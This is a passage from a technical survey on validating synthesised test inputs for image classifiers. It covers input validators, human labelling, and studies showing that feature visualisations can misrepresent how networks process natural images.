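Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, turned this into a test of validity, now known as distribution-aware input validation (DAIV). It works as follows:

1. Train a VAE on the same images as the network under test.
2. Score ordinary images from the domain, along with a set of known outliers.
3. Try a range of thresholds and keep the one that best separates the two sets.
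4. Reject any synthesised image that scores below this threshold.

The outliers should have the same dimensions as the ordinary images but show different kinds of objects. Dola and colleagues used clothing from Fashion-MNIST as outliers for MNIST digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers for SVHN house numbers.

For each pixel $i$, the decoder produces a mean $\hat\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$. The score is the probability of the original image under these values, whose logarithm is

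$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_i \left[\frac{(x_i - \hat\mu_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2} + \log \hat\sigma_i\right] + \text{constant}$$

Dividing by $\hat\sigma_i^2$ makes the score very sensitive to changes where the VAE predicts little variation. Suppose it predicts that a background pixel is black, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Brightening that pixel by 0.1 lowers the log score by 0.01/0.0008 = 12.5. Brightening 400 such pixels by the same amount lowers it by 5,000, although a person could still read the digit easily.

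Dola and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of rejected images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the validator rejects. At the best threshold for SVHN, the validator wrongly rejected 2.4% of the house numbers and wrongly accepted 6.19% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For MNIST, the rates were 0.3% and 1.42%.

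The proportion of accepted inputs that are valid also depends on how many invalid inputs the search produced. The table applies the SVHN error rates to two batches of 1,000 images. The last row assumes that the validator wrongly accepts half of the invalid images.

| Batch | Valid images accepted | Invalid images accepted | Invalid share of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 valid, 100 invalid | 878 | 6 | 0.7% |
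| 100 valid, 900 invalid | 98 | 56 | 36% |
| 100 valid, 900 invalid, half of these accepted | 98 | 450 | 82% |

The last row may be closer to practice. A VAE trained on house numbers can easily detect that a photograph of a frog is an outlier, but an invalid synthesised image usually starts as a real house number and keeps most of its pixels.

Outliers can also receive misleadingly high scores. Dola and colleagues warn that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can score SVHN images higher than CIFAR-10 images, and they chose to work with MNIST and SVHN partly to avoid this problem.

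### SelfOracle

SelfOracle needs no outliers. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced it to warn a self-driving car that it had entered unfamiliar conditions, and testers later adopted it as a validator. It measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds each image, using the average squared difference between the pixels. It then fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on ordinary training images:

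$$f(e) = \frac{\beta^\alpha}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, e^{\alpha - 1} \exp(-\beta e)$$

Here *e* is the error, α sets the shape of the curve, and β sets how quickly its tail falls away. The tester picks a false-alarm rate ε, the share of ordinary images they are willing to reject, and the program finds the threshold θ that leaves this share of the curve above it:

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1 - \varepsilon)$$

where *F* is the cumulative distribution. On one set of driving images, the fitted values were α = 15 and β = 392, which give an average error of 15/392 = 0.038. The thresholds are then:

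| False-alarm rate | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.05% | 0.079 |
| 0.01% | 0.086 |

The program would reject an image with an error of 0.07 at a rate of 1% but accept it at a rate of 0.01%. At the lower rate, only about six of the 60,000 MNIST training images should exceed the threshold, so the threshold's value depends on how well the Gamma curve fits the extreme tail, where there is almost no data.

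The false-alarm rate does not measure how many invalid images the validator accepts. In simulated driving with three steering networks, SelfOracle with a VAE and a 5% false-alarm rate raised the alarm before 77% of crashes and departures from the road. At a 1% rate, this fell to 56%. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the detector caught almost nothing at still lower rates.

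### Invalid inputs and inflated coverage

Dola and colleagues used their validator to examine three test generators on four MNIST and four SVHN networks. DeepXplore and DLFuzz are gradient-based, while DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic reasoning about which inputs would activate new neurons.

On average, the validator rejected 42% of the generated inputs. On MNIST, it rejected more than 90% of the images from DeepXplore's rectangle rule and less than 1% of those from its dirt rule. It rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's inputs on three of the MNIST networks and 9% to 20% on the SVHN networks. It rejected all of DeepConcolic's inputs.

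These figures depend heavily on the validator. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, the new validator rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images and more than 60% of its SVHN images. The two validators disagreed on synthesised images even though both had separated the original datasets from the easy outliers with an F-measure above 0.9.

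The study also found that invalid inputs can inflate neuron coverage. In ordinary software, an invalid input usually triggers separate error-handling code. A neural network has no such code, so valid and invalid inputs activate many of the same neurons. In one 52-neuron network, DeepXplore's first 100 valid images covered 69% of the neurons, its first 100 invalid images covered 67%, and both sets together covered 81%. But the combined set was twice as large, so another 100 valid images might also have raised coverage.

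Across all networks, tools and four measures of coverage, the invalid inputs covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. A third of all the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid inputs. Without DeepConcolic, the published figures show invalid inputs covering at least as much in 38 of 64 comparisons, or 59%. Even this lower figure is a reason not to treat high coverage as a sign of good tests.

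Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that gradient ascent favoured valid images while searching for failures. This produced 5.6 times as many valid inputs on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, and cut the average time per valid input from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. However, the same VAE was used to guide the search and to check the results. The search may have produced images that only score well on that particular VAE, so an independent validator or human labels would give better evidence of success.

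### Do validators agree with people?

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement on images from five tools: the pixel-based DeepXplore and DLFuzz, the generator-based Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, and DeepJanus, which alters vector drawings. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all intended to show a 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet images of pizzas.

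The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing platform, and two of them judged each image. For digits, the judges chose a number from 0 to 9 or said that the image was not a digit. For ImageNet, they chose between pizza, the class the network had predicted, another real object and no real object. The researchers discarded an image if its two judges disagreed about whether it was valid.

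In the table, the last column is the share of valid images that still showed the intended class.

| Task | Generator | Valid, DAIV | Valid, SelfOracle | Valid, people | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
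| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

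Riccio and Tonella report that the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people on 78%. Both averages weight each task equally, although ImageNet supplied only 80 of the 1,080 images. Weighting each image equally lowers the acceptance rate from 84% to 78%.

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because people considered most of the images valid. Adding up the published counts for all three tasks gives the following:

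| Validator | Valid images accepted | Valid images rejected | Invalid images accepted | Invalid images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 603 | 216 | 55 | 40 |
| SelfOracle | 712 | 107 | 66 | 29 |

A program that accepted every image as valid would have matched human judgements on 819 of these 914 images, or 90%. SelfOracle matched them on 81% and DAIV on 70%. Neither rejected any of the invalid MNIST or ImageNet images. SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 house numbers from DeepJanus, which included all 29 of its correct rejections but also 46 images that people could read.

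The validators failed in opposite ways on simple and complex images. Real MNIST digits have a completely black background, so faint noise from DeepXplore or DLFuzz makes an image unlike anything in the training data, even when the digit is clear. DeepJanus had a similar problem on SVHN, because it generated black-and-white digits while the real ones are colour photographs.

On ImageNet, the VAEs had learned such a wide range of edges, colours and textures that they could rebuild almost any picture. Sinvad produced some incoherent patchworks of these details, and both validators accepted them. DAIV also needed outliers, for which Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities. The VAE rebuilt many of those well too, so no threshold clearly separated them from the ImageNet pictures. Riccio and Tonella conclude that the validators check whether an image resembles the training data, while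 people check whether it means something in the domain.

SelfOracle was probably lenient partly because Riccio and Tonella set its false-alarm rate to 0.01%, far below the rates at which it had worked for driving. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) used the same rate to check unusual test images, and *XMutant* (2025) used 0.05%, which it wrongly gives as the original study's rate. Both cite SelfOracle's high agreement with people as a reason to use it, but that agreement is weak support because SelfOracle detected so few invalid images.

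Neither validator checks whether an input keeps its original label. SelfOracle and DAIV both accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers. Two people agreed on the validity of 74 and judged 67 of them valid, but only about six of the 67 still showed a 5. Because of this limitation, Maryam and colleagues left automated validators out of their comparison of image generators.

*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) raises two further objections. Outlier detection uses only the edge of a distribution and doesn't account for which inputs are common within it. Generative models also tend to encode features such as shapes and filter out small changes to individual pixels, so they may fail to detect speckle. The MNIST results show that this doesn't always happen, at least when the normal background is perfectly uniform.

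### Validators that ask for help

Ghobari and colleagues designed a validator called HiL-TV that learns from human labels. It uses a simple classifier to combine the 13 similarity measures for each pair of original and altered images. People first label a small part of the dataset. The classifier then labels the rest, and HiL-TV accepts only the labels whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. People label a few of the remaining pairs, HiL-TV retrains the classifier, and the process repeats until every pair has a label.

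On the power-line photographs, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On CIFAR-10, the same accuracies required people to label 48.8% and 82.1%. These figures count every pair labelled by people as correct. At 96% overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, all the errors were therefore among the 51.2% of pairs that the program judged, and its accuracy on those pairs was about 92%. Accepting every pair would have given 81% accuracy.

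The researchers chose these results after measuring the accuracy of 720 combinations of settings, which a tester could not do without a fully labelled dataset. In a separate comparison with fixed settings and equal numbers of labels, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy. Combining several measures improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over a validator that used only visual information fidelity, and by 15 points over one that used only a VAE's reconstruction error. That error had almost no correlation with validity on the power-line photographs (0.02). Ghobari and colleagues think this was probably because they hadn't adapted the VAE's design to that dataset.

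Asking people about uncertain pairs added another 7.5 points. Part of this gain may come from an easier test, because the comparison excluded the training pairs, which included difficult ones that people had labelled. However, the method is meant to hand difficult pairs to people.

HiL-TV can learn any standard that people apply consistently, and its two datasets used different standards. For CIFAR-10, a pair was valid if people gave both images the same label, "car" or "not car". For the power-line photographs, labellers also rejected unnatural lighting and invented objects, and experts checked that the altered photograph still showed the same defects. A tester could also use HiL-TV on images from multi-stage gradient ascent, but would need new labels, because a classifier trained to detect unrealistic snow may not detect coordinated speckle.

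*TestifAI* (2026) uses a signal that is easier to obtain. It tests combinations of changes such as blur and brightness, and lets the user set a limit on KID, a relative of the Fréchet Inception Distance, to separate failures under plausible conditions from those on badly degraded images. To save computation, it predicts the scores of complex combinations from simpler ones. But its examples include combinations with equal KID scores where people could identify the objects in only one. A limit on KID would treat both the same way.

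### Asking people

Human labelling is the most direct check on validity and label preservation, but the result depends on how testers ask the question. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors saw each image with its intended class and judged whether it was a valid example of that class. Assessors who already know the intended digit is a 4 can more easily see a 4 in an ambiguous scribble. Riccio and Tonella used a stricter test, in which assessors had to choose the digit themselves.

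That 2026 study examined truncation, which limits a generator to more typical codes. On MNIST, people accepted 44% of failures without truncation, 80% at a moderate setting and 68% at a stronger one. Each figure comes from 25 runs, so the apparent drop from 80% to 68% amounts to three images, and the best setting remains uncertain. The initial rise from 11 accepted images to 20 is more convincing.

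Leaving out images that people disagree about can also make a generator look better. On SVHN, people considered 81% of the remaining images valid on average, but only 296 of all 500 images (59%) received two votes for validity. If validity requires a person to be confident about the label, it makes little sense to ignore the images that divide people.

Testers rarely have time to label every image. *DiffGAN* (2024) had experts label a subset, then used bootstrapping to estimate how many of all the generated images were valid. In bootstrapping, a program repeatedly draws a new sample from the labelled images, allowing repeats, and recalculates the valid share each time. Suppose experts find 150 valid images among 200 chosen at random from 5,000. Most of the recalculated shares will fall between 69% and 81%, so the full set probably contains between 3,450 and 4,050 valid images. Bootstrapping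 measures the uncertainty due to sampling, but it can't correct for a sample that wasn't random or a mistake that all the experts share.

*VLTest* (2026) shows why labels need checking separately from validity. It alters images, questions or both to find errors in models that answer questions about pictures. The correct answer had changed in 14.8% of the candidate failures, while only 2.1% were invalid or too uncertain for the tool's automated judge to decide. The judge confirmed 86% to 92% of the failures caused by altering only the image, but 75% to 83% of those where both parts had changed and either alteration could change the correct answer.

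To check the judge, nine graduate students decided on the correct answer before they saw the model's output. This order matters because a plausible wrong answer can influence someone who reads it first. The study also had the tool rebuild unaltered seeds, and the model's output changed for 4% to 9% of them. A tester who uses a generator should therefore run this control before attributing a changed output to the alteration.

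None of these procedures directly tests realism. Riccio and Tonella's assessors, for example, had no way to report that a legible digit looked artificial. A tester could separately ask assessors whether each image looks like a real scan, and include genuine scans to find out how often people reject them. But people may not notice a small coordinated change.

### Comparing with the field

Field data can expose changes that people consider plausible but that never happen. Riccio and Tonella argue that pixel changes like those made by DeepXplore and DLFuzz are hard to find in the real world unless a camera malfunctions, and that such tools are therefore better suited to security testing. They don't check this against camera records, and none of the other validation studies described here compares its synthesised inputs with records from a deployed system.

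A post office could make the comparison with recent scans, which wouldn't need labels. Finding the scan most similar to each synthesised image is not enough, because a slightly altered 4 will always resemble some ordinary 4. The tester has to look for the alteration itself, such as a particular flourish or pattern of noise, and to do so in enough scans. If a feature occurs in a fraction *p* of the mail, the chance that *n* independent scans contain no example is

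$$(1 - p)^n$$

This is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. Finding no example in 30,000 scans therefore suggests that the feature occurs less than once in 10,000 items. Ruling out a feature that occurs once in ten million with the same confidence would take about 30 million scans. Even then, the result would apply only to mail the office had already received.

Sometimes there are no relevant records to compare synthesised images with. The power-line photographs came from South Korea, and SmartInside AI, which supplied them, added snow to test its system for Canada before using it there. In a case like this, synthesised images are most useful before the tester can compare them with images from the field.

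A strict validity check could also remove conditions that the system will meet. For example, Ghobari and colleagues class a snowy image as invalid if it is so white that even an expert could not find a defect in it. That is reasonable for testing whether the network found the defect, but a Canadian winter will produce such images, and the company still needs to know whether its system would report that it can't see or would declare the equipment sound. Similarly, SelfOracle's reconstruction error rose in heavy rain at night because the training images showed sunshine, so a tester using it as a validator might discard rainy scenes that a car will eventually drive through.

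Dola and colleagues suggest putting a validator in front of the deployed network, so that unfamiliar inputs produce an error message instead of a classification. Testers would then check the network on valid inputs and the validator on a much wider range of inputs. A white-out and a speckled 4 that no scanner has produced would both be useful tests of the validator, although only the white-out is likely to happen.

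## Whether the network treats synthesised inputs like natural ones

Validators and human judges examine the synthesised input, but a tester with access to the network can also examine how the network processes it. Two inputs can produce the same activation in a neuron through different paths in the network, and a synthesised input may activate its target through a path that natural inputs never use.

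Suppose a target neuron has the activation max(0, U + V − 1), where U and V are neurons in the layer below. U responds to round shapes, and V responds to a fine checkerboard that rarely occurs in photographs. A photograph of a wheel might set U to 4 and V to 0, giving the target an activation of 3. Gradient ascent might instead find an image that sets U to 0 and V to 4. The target's activation is again 3, so the tester can see the difference only by checking the layer below. If the network misclassifies the second image, the tester learns something about how it handles checkerboards, but the result may not apply to wheels.

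In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied how differently a network can process synthesised and natural inputs, first in networks they had deliberately altered and then in an ordinary one.

### Networks built to mislead

Their first alteration is a small circuit that makes a neuron respond to one thing in photographs and another in synthesised images. It uses two existing neurons, F, which detects feathers, and D, which detects donuts. A separate classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. Three new neurons combine them:

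$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE) \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k) \qquad A = B + C$$

Here *k* is a constant larger than any activation of D or F. With *k* = 100, the circuit might behave as follows:

| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Image partway through a search | 0 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

For photographs, A always equals F. During a search, A equals D, so gradient ascent on A produces an image of a donut. A tester who looked only at that image would conclude that A detects donuts, although donuts have no effect on A in any photograph.

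The circuit depends on E, which has to distinguish synthesised images from natural ones. This is easy because a search from random noise never passes through anything like a photograph, and a small six-layer network separated the two kinds of image with 99.49% accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues added the circuit to every output neuron of InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet. This let them shuffle the synthesised images among the classes or replace them with a picture of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. On NINCO, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, the altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.6% of images.

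Another alteration, which needs no classifier, adds a "silent" unit to each neuron, with a bias so negative that no natural image in the data activates it. Gradient ascent usually produces much higher activations than natural images do, so it eventually switches the silent unit on, and that unit then determines what the synthesised image looks like. In a ResNet-50, this made the synthesised images for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

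The silent units also worked when the search started from a natural image, as it does for testers who use seeds. A tight limit on pixel changes might stop the search before it reaches the activations at which silent units operate, which are above the range seen in training. But some coverage methods are designed to reach activations above that range.

Both alterations require someone to tamper with the network. Geirhos and colleagues consider this rare, though a company could have a reason to mislead an outside auditor. They built the circuits mainly to show that a network's behaviour on natural images does not necessarily constrain the images that gradient ascent produces.

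### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues compared activations throughout InceptionV1 to find out whether unaltered networks also have this problem. They targeted output neurons because each one stands for a known class. If a synthesised "cat" excites the cat neuron in the same way as a photograph of a cat, the two images should also activate similar neurons in earlier layers.

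They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation between two images' activations in the same layer. The raw figure is hard to interpret because even two photographs of cats activate a layer differently. They therefore rescaled it using two kinds of natural pair:

$$\text{match} = \frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{syn}}$ is the average similarity between synthesised images and photographs of the same class. The other two terms are the average similarities between photographs of the same class and between photographs of different classes. If the three averages were 0.18, 0.42 and 0.12, the match would be (0.18 − 0.12)/(0.42 − 0.12) = 0.2. A match of 1 means synthesised cats resemble photographed cats as closely as photographed cats resemble one another. A match of 0 means synthesised cats resemble photographed cats no more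 than photographs of aeroplanes do.

Comparing every pair of validation images in all 138 layers and sub-layers of InceptionV1 would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers picked ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs the network misclassified.

The match was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers is expected, since a picture can show a cat without having the fine texture of a photograph. But the match stayed low even in layers that earlier researchers had described as detecting parts of objects, where a synthesised cat should share something with a real one. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same overall result.

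The researchers tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail this test by recalculating the natural baselines with NINCO and with ImageNet-V2, a newer collection that covers the original classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in either collection were still much more similar to one another than synthesised images were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

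Differences in layout can lower the correlation, and the control does not remove this problem. The largest layer has 802,816 activations because it applies the same 64 filters at 12,544 positions, and the correlation compares the images position by position. A synthesised image with cat faces scattered over the frame could activate the right filters in the wrong places and so have a low correlation. Photographs of cats also differ in layout, but photographers tend to put the subject near the centre. Averaging each filter's activations over all positions before comparing them would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

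The experiment also covers only one network and one synthesis method, which starts from noise and uses a weak natural prior. An input that differs only slightly from a real seed will probably share many of the seed's activations. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesised images do not explain how networks process natural ones, which is therefore a broader claim than their evidence supports. Their result is still a good reason to test whether a network processes the two alike instead of assuming that it does.

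### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better search could solve the problem. Their theorems assume a perfect search, which finds the inputs that give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. The theorems address whether someone who knows only this can predict the neuron's activation for any other input.

Two neurons with two input pixels each show why this can fail:

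$$P = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1 \qquad Q = 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both neurons reach their maximum of 1 when only the first pixel is white and their minimum of 0 when only the second is white, so a perfect search returns the same results for both. But P responds mainly to the first pixel being white, and Q mainly to the second being black. An all-white image produces an activation of 0.9 in P and 0.1 in Q. The safest prediction from the search results is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 for both neurons and makes no use of the maximising image.

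The general theorem covers every function that a neural network can compute. Without knowing anything else about the function, a person can predict the midpoint between its lowest and highest activations and never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule based on the maximum and minimum can guarantee a smaller error, because for any neuron and any such rule, there is another neuron with the same maximum and minimum for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. A related theorem shows that such a rule can't even be guaranteed to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

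Assuming a simpler function rarely helps. The same limit holds if the activation can only rise as the inputs rise. For convex functions, which never curve downwards, the guaranteed error falls only from half the range to a quarter. Exact prediction is always possible if the function is constant or a straight line with a single input. A known, sufficiently low limit on how fast the function changes can also make it possible to tell which extreme an activation is closer to.

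These results concern the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces pairs like P and Q. The theorems also apply to someone who has only the maximising and minimising images. A white-box tester has the weights and can calculate the activation for any input, but can't infer from the synthesised image alone how the neuron behaves on ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues note that the same argument extends to the natural images that activate a neuron most, since these too show only one end of its range.

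### Changing the natural images instead

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, separated the two kinds of image from the other side. They changed which natural images activate a channel most, where a channel is a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions. They did this by fine-tuning AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, with two aims:

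$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha L_{\text{attack}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{maintain}}$$

The first term depends on the attack. One version lowers each channel's activations on the ten images that activate it most strongly. Another uses 100 pictures of goldfish and penalises every training image that activates the channel more strongly than those pictures do. The second term penalises changes to the network's predictions.

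Both versions worked on all the channels of the last convolutional layer at once. After the second attack, many channels had goldfish as some or all of their top images. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point and stayed above 56%.

Nanfack and colleagues then synthesised images for several channels before and after the attacks. They judged by eye that the images were largely unchanged, apart from some broad variation in the pattern. One synthesised image still suggested that its channel responded to cats, although most of the channel's top photographs now showed goldfish.

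This doesn't mean that synthesised images are harder to manipulate, since Nanfack and colleagues never attacked them directly. Geirhos and colleagues' silent units change the synthesised images while leaving the response to natural ones intact. The channels also kept some of their original behaviour after fine-tuning. After the goldfish attack, the ranking of images by activation still had an average correlation of 0.65 with the original. The attack changed the top of the list much more than the rest, so a tester who wants to know how a channel usually behaves should also look at images from further down.

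### Can people predict a neuron's response?

If synthesised images show what a neuron responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its activation on new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels from InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either synthesised or natural. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more. To make the task as easy as possible, the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range.

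In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised references and 92% with natural ones. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With natural references, they were also more confident in their correct answers and gave them about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, with 72% correct for synthesised references and 91% for natural ones. Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference.

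The photographs in the question are natural, which may seem to give natural references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. A tester who wants to predict ordinary errors needs to know this too.

Photographs from the extreme ends of the range are still unusual inputs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test with nine networks and 767 units, and natural references worked better for every network. For two of the networks, they also made the task slightly harder by taking the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy then fell almost to 50% with synthesised references and also fell sharply with natural ones, so neither kind of example is much help in understanding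 how a unit responds over the rest of the range.

Geirhos and colleagues used data from this study to test their theory's prediction that simpler neurons should be easier to understand. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they measured how much the gradient changed direction at the start of a search. People were more accurate on units where it turned less (rank correlation −0.36), but accuracy was unrelated to how straight the whole search was (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

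### Do synthesised inputs isolate causes?

Supporters of synthesised images argue that features which usually occur together are hard to separate in natural images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, whose frequency-based search most of these experiments used, claimed in 2017 that optimisation separates the causes of a neuron's behaviour from features that only correlate with it. The photographs that most activate a neuron for dogs' eyes will be full of dogs' faces, and a person looking at them can't tell which part matters. Gradient ascent pushes the image towards a whole face only if the rest of the face also raises the activation.

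*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) describes a ResNet-18 whose output neuron for "Siberian husky" was most active on pictures of dog sleds with several dogs and also gave high scores to snowy scenes. These natural images alone don't show whether the neuron responds to the dogs, the snow or both.

Borowski and colleagues' task couldn't settle this argument, because a person can choose the right photograph by recognising a correlated feature. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore designed a task about interventions in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each of two copies. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still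 activated the channel more. For example, someone who knew that the channel responded to eyes would choose the copy with the eyes visible.

Each of five groups of 50 people saw different reference images:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised | 67% |
| Natural, mixed or partly blurred | 66% to 67% |

The blurred references were natural images with everything except the most important patch out of focus. Synthesised images helped a little, but no more than the other references. Always choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object scored 63% without any references. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the participants, so carelessness by the participants is unlikely to explain the result.

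These results weaken the causal argument without refuting it. A square of fixed size may cover both the eyes and the nose, and then knowing the exact cause would not help. People may also fail to recognise a cause that the image does contain. Changing the pixels certainly caused the activation to rise in the synthesised image, but the layer-by-layer comparison raises a different doubt about whether the same cause operates in photographs. In the earlier example, the checkerboard excites the target through V, but it does not contribute to the activation when the input shows a wheel.

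As with the grass behind the lawnmower, a tester can check a suspected cause by editing it out of real photographs. For huskies, the tester can replace the snow, then replace the dogs instead, and compare how far the activation falls each time. The synthesised image suggests the cause, and the edited photographs test it. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend synthesised images for exploration but not for confirmation.

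Recent results differ on how serious the problem is. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applied activation maximisation to concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". It used random transformations after each step to prevent speckle. The resulting images for six concepts showed exaggerated features of each concept, consistent with the natural images that best matched each vector. This is more encouraging than Geirhos and colleagues' result, but it rests on visual inspection, and an image can look like a horse to a person without activating the earlier layers as a natural image of a horse does.

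*VITAL* tries to close the gap during the search by matching activations in several earlier layers to those for real images. Because it compares sorted lists of activations, it ignores where in the image each one occurs. An image of a horse with its parts jumbled could therefore score well on this measure but poorly on a position-by-position correlation. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues still listed as a problem inputs that excite a unit without resembling natural images, and warned that hand-designed constraints against them may introduce their own biases.

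### Reporting the match

Testers could report the internal match for each synthesised input alongside its distance from the seed and the validator's verdict. In their experiments on pathways, Hashemifar and colleagues measured whether the flagged neurons were active, but not whether the rest of the network behaved as it does on real images. Adapting Geirhos and colleagues' comparison to a test of this kind would involve the following steps:

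1. Find natural inputs that excite the target neurons about as strongly as the synthesised input does.
2. Record the activations in every layer for these inputs, the synthesised input and a random sample of other natural inputs.
3. Leave out the target neurons, because the search has set their activations directly.
4. Calculate the match in each layer, using pairs of natural inputs that excite the target for $s_{\text{same}}$, and pairs in which only one does for $s_{\text{diff}}$.
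5. Calculate the same score for some natural inputs held back from step 1, and report what share of them score lower than the synthesised input.

The last step shows whether a low score is unusual. If a synthesised 4 has a match score of 0.3 in the third layer and 40 of 100 real digits score lower, its score is not unusual. If none of the real digits score lower, the network is probably processing the synthesised digit differently.

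When the search starts from a seed, the tester should also report the seed's own score. An altered 4 keeps most of its seed's activations, so a match of 0.7 is less reassuring if the seed scored 1.1. Adding random noise to the seed, of the same size as the search's alteration, would show whether any change of that size lowers the score as much. If the search used a method like *VITAL*, the most informative layers are the ones it didn't try to match.

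A realistic input may also get a low match, since fog or an unfamiliar camera can produce unusual activations. Real photographs taken in such conditions would help to interpret the score, as NINCO did for Geirhos and colleagues. A high match doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies, since a 4 altered into a 9 may closely match real 9s.

Sometimes the tester will find no natural inputs for the first step. This can easily happen when a pathway's neurons were never active together on real data, or when the target activation is higher than any seen in training. The match is then undefined, and the tester should report that, along with the highest activation that any natural input reached.

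## What a failure on a synthesised input says about deployment

An input that people can label confidently but the network misclassifies shows that the network can fail. It does not show how often the network will fail in use, because the search generates inputs for their effect on certain neurons, regardless of how rare such inputs are. One verified example can still be decisive, for instance by showing a breach of a contract that requires the network never to misread a clearly written 4. Estimating how many 4s the network will misread each year also requires data about the mail it will process.

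When multi-stage gradient ascent lowers accuracy to 27%, that figure is the accuracy on inputs the search produced. A different step size or stopping rule would have produced different inputs and probably a different figure. Published failure rates of this sort are therefore not estimates of how often a model will fail in deployment.

### From test failures to a failure rate in use

In principle, a tester can correct for the way the search chose its inputs. Let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be 1 if the network fails on input **x** and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability density of that input in deployment, and $q(\mathbf{x})$ its density among the synthesised inputs. The failure rate in use is the average of $f$ over the deployment distribution. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns it into an average over synthesised inputs:

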